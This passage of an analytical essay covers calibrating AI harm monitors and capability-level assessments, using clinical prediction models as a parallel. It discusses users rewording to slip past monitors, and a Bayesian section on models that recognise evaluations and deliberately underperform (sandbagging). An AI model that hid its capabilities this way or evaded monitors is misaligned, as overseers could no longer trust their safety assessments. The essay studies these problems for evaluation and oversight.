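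The nearest clinical parallel is a change in how doctors record a predictor once a model uses it. Van Calster and colleagues note that introducing a model may improve these measurements, which is good in itself but can distort the predictions. But doctors have no general reason to make sick patients score low, whereas malicious users want low scores and will keep using whatever wording gets them.

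The outcome-mix correction can't help when malicious users learn to write less conspicuously. The earlier monitor gives a high score to 80% of severe conversations and 5% of the others. If 0.5% of conversations are severe, a high score means a 7.4% probability of severe harm, and a low score means 0.1%. If only 40% of severe conversations get a high score after users change how they write, the right probabilities become 3.9% and 0.3%. The correction would change nothing, because 0.5% of conversations are still severe. Recalibrating on new labels would correct the probabilities, but it couldn't restore the monitor's c statistic, which would fall from 0.88 to 0.68.

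### A new chatbot behind the same monitor

When a hospital buys a new scanner or test kit, a prediction model's inputs change even though the patients are the same. Van Calster and colleagues point out that better measurements can worsen the model's performance, because the developers fitted it to the old ones. A new chatbot changes whether a response is harmful as well as how it reads, whereas a new scanner doesn't affect whether a hip is broken.

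Replacing one AI model with another can greatly change the severity of unsafe responses, as OpenAI found when it compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. There is little direct evidence on how such a replacement affects a harm classifier's calibration, and Liu and colleagues used very small samples in their comparison across chatbots.

A company can test for this before launch by running stored prompts through the new chatbot and labelling a sample of its responses. It can reuse old labels only for users' prompts. The test works better for single responses than for long conversations, because users would have replied differently to the new chatbot's answers. A launch in a new language needs a similar test beforehand, with new prompts from speakers of that language.

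### Revised definitions of harm

Clinical definitions vary too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of delirium models, in which researchers used ten methods of assessment, from formal scales to nurses' observations. As a result, the measured incidence varied widely. But researchers used all these methods to detect the same condition, whereas a company's policy defines what counts as a violation, so a correct label can become wrong as soon as the company changes the policy.

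The old probabilities are sometimes still useful. If the company merges moderate and severe harm, it can add their probabilities. If it moves threats against a named person from moderate to severe, it can't calculate the new probabilities from the old ones. Suppose such threats make up 30% of moderate conversations. Moving 30% of every moderate-harm probability to severe harm would give the right average, but the company should move all of it if a conversation clearly contains such a threat and none of it if the conversation clearly doesn't. An entirely new category is even harder to handle because the old output contains no probability for it.

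Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, measured the effect of a policy revision on 50,000 posts from the social network Xiaohongshu. Moderators sorted posts about antagonism between men and women into four risk levels, and new exemptions in the revised policy changed the labels of 10,000 posts. Averaged over the levels, a fine-tuned classifier's precision (the share of its labels that are right) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall (the share of each level's posts that it finds) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. A classifier that ignored the revision would have had a recall of roughly 63%, so this one apparently adapted very little.

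To label a post, the team's own system, CaseLaw, finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled ones and takes a vote among those that are similar enough. After the team updated the library's labels, precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% and recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. The fine-tuned classifier apparently received no new labels, so this doesn't show that CaseLaw is better than retraining. Precision and recall also don't measure calibration. If the company treated the share of votes as a probability, it would need the outcome-mix correction, because Lu and colleagues recommend a library with balanced labels.

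*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) says that guard models with fixed categories need retraining or relabelling to cover new ones. Some newer classifiers take the policy as input along with the content, and *CoPE* (2025) describes several that can adapt to new rules this way. But a model that accepts a new policy may not follow it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing image guards often recognise risky content but don't reliably apply changed rules.

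Whichever kind of classifier it uses, the company should relabel its stored validation conversations under the new policy, starting with those near the changed boundary. Labelling one sample under both policies would also separate the effect of the new definition from any change in what users write.

### When a correct prediction looks like a false alarm

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as a case of performative prediction, because deploying a model changes the cases it receives.

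Suppose the monitor reads the start of each conversation and estimates the probability that severe harm will follow. Of 100,000 conversations, it gives 800 a probability of 50% and the other 99,200 a probability of 0.1%, and both probabilities are correct. The company then starts blocking the 800, which prevents all the harm in them.

| Result | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm in the 800 high-scoring conversations | 400 | 0 |
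| Severe harm in the other 99,200 | 99 | 99 |
| Observed/expected | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| c statistic | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The monitor has prevented 400 severe harms, but the records show 800 false alarms and a c statistic no better than guessing. If the company recalibrated the monitor on these records, it would lower the 50% probability to almost zero and stop blocking. Harms like those 400 would then occur, and the next recalibration would raise the probability again.

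Repeated updating can also settle down instead of swinging back and forth. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, where the predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. Stability is not always desirable. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A stable model might predict 30%, leading to a milder treatment than the patient needs, which leaves the risk at 30%.

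Predictions can be self-fulfilling as well as self-defeating. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Denying these patients treatment makes them die sooner, which raises the model's c statistic. A monitor could have a similar effect if a wrongful block provoked a user into writing abuse, which reviewers then labelled harmful.

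Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has had no effect on outcomes. Their proof covers a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. For a harm monitor, the implication depends on what the label measures. If it measures harm that happens after the monitor acts, stable calibration suggests that the interventions do nothing. Stable calibration is desirable when the label instead describes text the user had already written, because blocking can't change that label.

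Strict rules can hide improvements too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that denies a form of life support to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology improved enough to help them, the hospital would not find out. A company that always blocks one type of medical question would never learn that its newer chatbot could answer such questions safely.

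Retraining a model on altered outcomes can damage it substantially. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. At a fixed sensitivity of 90%, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. It lost 8% to 15% when its developers trained it after the hospital had introduced a different model that predicts kidney injury. A company that runs several monitors should therefore record which of them intervened in each conversation.

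### Labels that do not depend on the action

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to label what the user wrote without seeing the monitor's score or whether it blocked the conversation. A block then can't make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. But this label doesn't show whether the chatbot would have given dangerous help, and a blocked conversation ends before later messages in which harm might have appeared. The company could recover some of this missing information by having the chatbot draft a response, withholding it from the user and labelling the draft.

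Leaving blocked conversations out of the check doesn't work. Feng and colleagues point out that untreated patients disproportionately have a low predicted risk, and the same is true of conversations that aren't blocked. If the company blocks every conversation above a threshold, it has none left for checking whether the probabilities above that threshold were right.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a random holdout set, a group of people for whom doctors don't use the risk model. They calculate the best size of this set for a model that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Of 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they would hold out about 10,300, or 2.6%. By their figures, this group would have roughly 15 to 35 more cases than if doctors had used the model. They argue that a holdout set can be more ethical than none, because without one the whole population gets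 less accurate predictions.

That argument is much weaker for severe harm from AI. The women in the holdout set would still get the usual care, whereas a dangerous conversation that the company deliberately lets through could hurt someone who never agreed to take part. To estimate the 50% in the example to within about ten percentage points, the company would have to let through 100 of the 800 conversations and allow about 50 severe harms. A holdout seems defensible for warnings about moderate harm, but not for blocks that prevent severe harm. For severe harm, the company could have people review a random sample of the conversations it would otherwise block automatically, before the user sees any response.

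Random audits of unflagged conversations don't require letting any extra harm through, but they intrude on privacy because reviewers must read many harmless conversations for each severe one they find. The company should at least remove names and limit who can see the text.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model improves outcomes with a cluster randomised trial, in which some caregivers have access to the model and others don't. A company could test its warnings this way by switching them on in randomly chosen regions and comparing the amount of harm there with that in the other regions. The trial would measure their benefit even if the warnings made the original probabilities look wrong.

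### Calibration or worst-case testing

Calibration is arguably the wrong target when users adapt. A calibrated probability of 1% means that about 1% of past conversations with that score were severe, but malicious users can search for wording that gets the same score. A tester should therefore measure how often a skilled and persistent person can get past the monitor. Even if the monitor misses only 2% of attempts on average, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

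However, a company can't set a threshold or decide how many reviewers to hire from a worst-case error rate alone. If testers get 20 of 100 attempts past the monitor, the company still doesn't know whether to expect five severe conversations per million or 5,000, or how many harmless conversations a lower threshold would flag. The rate also depends on the testers' skill and time, so it means little without a stated limit on both.

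The company needs both calibration on recent random samples and the worst-case miss rate, and which matters more depends on who causes the harm. Suppose a million conversations include 5,000 severe ones from ordinary users and 20 from determined attackers. If the monitor misses 20% of the severe conversations from ordinary users and half of those from attackers, it misses 1,000 and 10 respectively. For common harms such as threats, calibration is therefore much more useful. For a catastrophic harm that only determined attackers attempt, the ten misses could account for nearly all the expected damage, and no realistic sample would contain enough cases to check the probabilities. The company should then use the worst-case rate to decide whether it can rely on the monitor or needs other safeguards, such as a chatbot that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

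## Assigning a whole AI model to a capability level

A dangerous request that gets past a monitor matters most if the AI model can help with it. Developers judge this by assigning the whole model to a capability level in each domain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on tests and expert judgement, and none appears to publish probabilities over its levels. They could publish them, but each developer has so few models that a calibration check would reveal only very large errors.

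### How developers define and assign levels

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after expert assessments and evaluations of an upcoming model, Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

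Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two kinds of level, Critical Capability Levels and the newer Tracked Capability Levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked levels apply once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its assessments as holistic. They combine early-warning tests with a broader analysis of the model's capabilities, and end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

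Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for several dangers, only some of which form an ordered scale. For chemical and biological weapons, a model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of these weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. Other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and automated research. An ordinal model would therefore suit the weapons thresholds but not the full set of thresholds.

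In 2024, Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests to decide these questions. Its experts now write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihoods in words such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely".

### A threshold met on expected progress

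On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models.

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automating AI research. The first is to have models that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling. At twice the rate, one year brings two years' progress, so if a year at the earlier rate multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year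 at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Analysing the data in other ways gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

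The estimate is close to the threshold. In a rough calculation that assumes the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the log scale, the probability of a factor of at least 2 is about 37% if the curve is centred on 1.9 and about 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval. That range leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't make a much better estimate.

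People who looked at this evidence reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet". Cotra concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. The table compares these conclusions with Anthropic's own, as Zinner reports them.

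| Date (2026) | Who | What the verdict concerns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Pace of progress by mid-July | Less than doubled |
| 5 November | METR | Models of 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| 6 November | Cotra | Pace of progress by the autumn | Crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 alone | Not crossed, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Expected models and overall pace | Crossed |

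Anthropic's two November verdicts are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's progress. But this leaves even the unit of a calibration check unclear, because a case could be one model or a whole research programme.

### Why 20 judgements barely test calibration

Suppose a judge makes 20 independent judgements about capability levels, each with 90% confidence, and 16 prove right. The judge seems overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated judge would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time:

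$$P(X\le 16)=\sum_{x=0}^{16}\binom{20}{x}\,0.9^{x}\,0.1^{20-x}\approx 0.13$$

A 95% confidence interval for the judge's true accuracy runs from about 56% to 94%. A good record would also be weak evidence, because a judge who is right only 80% of the time has a 21% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20. A company would need roughly 75 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting that such a judge's 90% confidence is too high. If it assessed one new model a month, collecting that many in one domain would take more than six years.

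Real judgements are also related. If the 20 judgements cover five models in four domains each, a mistake such as testing a model with poor tools could affect all four judgements about it. In the extreme case where the four judgements about each model are all right or all wrong, a perfectly calibrated judge would get 16 or fewer right 41% of the time.

Someone also has to decide which judgements "prove right". Pathologists could examine the tumours in the ADNEX study, but nobody can let a novice build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps. The reference label is therefore another judgement, subject to the label errors covered earlier. Some of these labels are also deliberately cautious. Suppose a developer labels a model Critical whenever the probability that it has reached that level is at least 5%, and a forecaster correctly gives each of ten models a 10% probability. The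 developer would label all ten Critical, so the forecaster would seem to underestimate the rate tenfold. Anthropic's November verdict is even harder to use as a label because it is partly a forecast, so checking earlier forecasts against it would compare one prediction with another.

The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April and July 2026 and its threshold for new weapons in May. It says the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, was still current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December.

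New AI models are usually more capable than earlier ones, whereas a hospital's next patients mostly resemble its previous ones. A correction fitted to earlier models therefore has to extrapolate to stronger ones. The outcome-mix correction doesn't work for a level that no earlier model reached, because it divides by that level's share of the old cases, which is zero. The tests are also becoming less informative about the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

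### Test scores as symptoms

A model's capability level is like a disease that doctors can't observe directly, and its test scores are like symptoms. Because the level causes the scores, a developer can use Bayes' rule to infer the level from the scores. The following invented example uses OpenAI's two levels.

Suppose that before testing, experts give a new model a 70% probability of being below High, 25% of being High and 5% of being Critical. They then test it on a set of dangerous tasks, which a model below High would pass 10% of the time, a High model 60% and a Critical model 95%. The new model fails. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of failure at that level gives 0.630, 0.100 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum gives the updated probabilities in the third column of the table.

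| Level | Before the test | After a failure | After a failure, if underperformance is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 70% | 86.0% | 82.2% |
| High | 25% | 13.7% | 16.3% |
| Critical | 5% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The last column allows for measurement error. A model can fail a test it is able to pass because the testers did not draw out its best performance (an elicitation shortfall) or because it recognised the test and held back. The column assumes a 20% chance that a High or Critical model underperforms for one of these reasons and succeeds only 10% of the time, like a weaker model. This makes the probability of Critical capability after a failure about four times as high, but barely changes the probability after a success, which falls from 18% to 17%.

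More tests of the same kind hardly help if the model underperforms on all of them. Ten more failed tests would lower the probability of High capability from 16% to 7%, but the probability of Critical capability only from 1.4% to 1.3%. Reducing the chance of underperformance from 20% to 5% would do more, since a single failed test would then leave a 0.6% probability of Critical capability. A developer that has already run several tests should therefore probably focus next on better elicitation and on checking whether the model deliberately underperforms.

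The 20% chance of underperformance is the hardest number to estimate. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, so the estimate could be furthest off for Critical models, where an error matters most. If their chance of underperformance were 50%, the probability of Critical capability after one failure would be 3%. Data from past models can't settle the question, because developers don't know about the cases in which a model fooled them.

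Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that they may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. OpenAI is developing evaluations for sandbagging, or intentional underperformance. Outsiders can also ask the developer what it knows. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. In the example, such answers would lower the 20%, but the size of the reduction is again a judgement.

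### Predictions that can be scored

Forecasts of individual tasks provide many more cases than judgements about levels. Before a test, evaluators could give the probability that the model will succeed at each of 200 tasks. If they were 90% confident in each forecast and got only 160 right, chance would be a very poor explanation, because with independent tasks a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 10,000 times. (Similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together, so the real evidence would be weaker.)

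Forecasting task results well doesn't guarantee a good judgement of the capability level, because success on a task may not mean much outside the test. METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, and its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review, so the test score overstated its ability. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model, comes closer to measuring what the thresholds describe. Developers could publish forecasts of the study's result in advance and score them with a proper scoring rule.

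A forecast needs a precisely defined outcome. Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% probability that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor below 1.5, 30% to a factor between 1.5 and 2, and 10% to a factor above 2. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is taken as the outcome, the forecast gets a log score of 1.20, slightly worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving each range one third. But the true factor could easily be above 2, and the score would then be 2.30. Asking forecasters to predict the estimate METR will publish avoids this ambiguity, but the score then measures how well they predict METR's estimate.

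Formal scores for forecasts of capability levels seem to be rare. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is a pilot study on a closely related subject, but some of the developments it discusses, such as AI agents matching human researchers on months-long projects, could take years to resolve. Informal evidence suggests that forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that another forecast for the year was a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, which is entirely below METR's confidence interval. Even if AI caused only 80% of the extra progress, that share alone would mean a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

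This is weak evidence about calibration. The second forecast had no probability. Mowshowitz mentions these forecasts to argue that people should have expected the acceleration, so he had no reason to look for accurate forecasts. Both also concern the same development, so they count as little more than one miss.

Pooling across domains could make better use of a short record. A hierarchical model for whether AI model $m$ reaches a level in domain $d$, given a predicted probability $p_{md}$, might be

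$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{md}=1)=a+u_d+w_m+\text{logit}(p_{md})$$

Here $a$ is the average error across all judgements, $u_d$ is the extra error in one domain, and $w_m$ is an error that affects every domain for one AI model, such as poor elicitation. Like the earlier random-effects model for products, this one pulls estimates based on few cases towards the average. Suppose the judge who was right in 16 out of 20 cases was right in three out of five in biology. If the overall rate of 80% counted as much as ten further judgements, the estimate for biology would be 11/15, or 73%, instead of 60%.

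Five models and four domains provide little information about how much the errors vary, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Pooling across companies would provide more cases, but companies define their levels differently, so a forecaster could be well calibrated for OpenAI's High level and still misjudge Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels.

Developers can also publish each expert's probability along with the average. If ten experts average 50% because all of them say 40% to 60%, they agree that the evidence is inconclusive. If five say 10% and five say 90%, they probably have different information or understand the threshold differently. Anthropic's July revision dealt with a misunderstanding of the threshold. People had asked whether the company would cross it if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it, so that the overall pace stayed constant.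 Two experts who agreed on every fact could have given opposite answers before Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

Asking more people doesn't guarantee good probabilities. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey about model use. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that it had found in its own research that calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get.

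### Whether to state a probability

The main argument for publishing probabilities is that the same words can describe probabilities that differ enough to matter for decisions. "Cannot rule out" could mean 2% or 60%. An accident that requires three independent "unlikely" failures has a probability of 0.8% if "unlikely" means 20%, but 0.0125% if it means 5%.

The public version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 but gave no probability. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and that it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A statement such as "a 35% probability that we have crossed the threshold" would have been much more informative than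 "less than 2", even if the right number was 20% or 50%.

The main argument against using probabilities here is false precision. A 3% risk from ADNEX and a 3% probability of Critical capability look alike, but only the first comes from a model that researchers have tested on thousands of patients. Small probabilities are the hardest to check. Suppose a judge says "not Critical" 20 times with 99% confidence and is right every time. A judge with a true accuracy of 99% would get all 20 right 82% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would do so 36% of the time. A perfect record is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 5%. A developer that wanted to release a model could also choose a number just below its limit, and nobody could prove the number wrong.

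These are good reasons not to use a single number as a release rule, but words are just as hard to check and easier to reinterpret later. A range is often enough for a decision. Suppose adding extra safeguards means a loss of 1 unit, and leaving a Critical model without them means a loss of 50. The safeguards are worthwhile if the probability of Critical capability is above 2%. If the experts' estimates run from 5% to 30%, the developer should add the safeguards without settling who is right. If they run from 0.5% to 5%, the choice depends on which experts are right, and no existing track record can settle that. The developer should then probably add the safeguards while it improves its tests.
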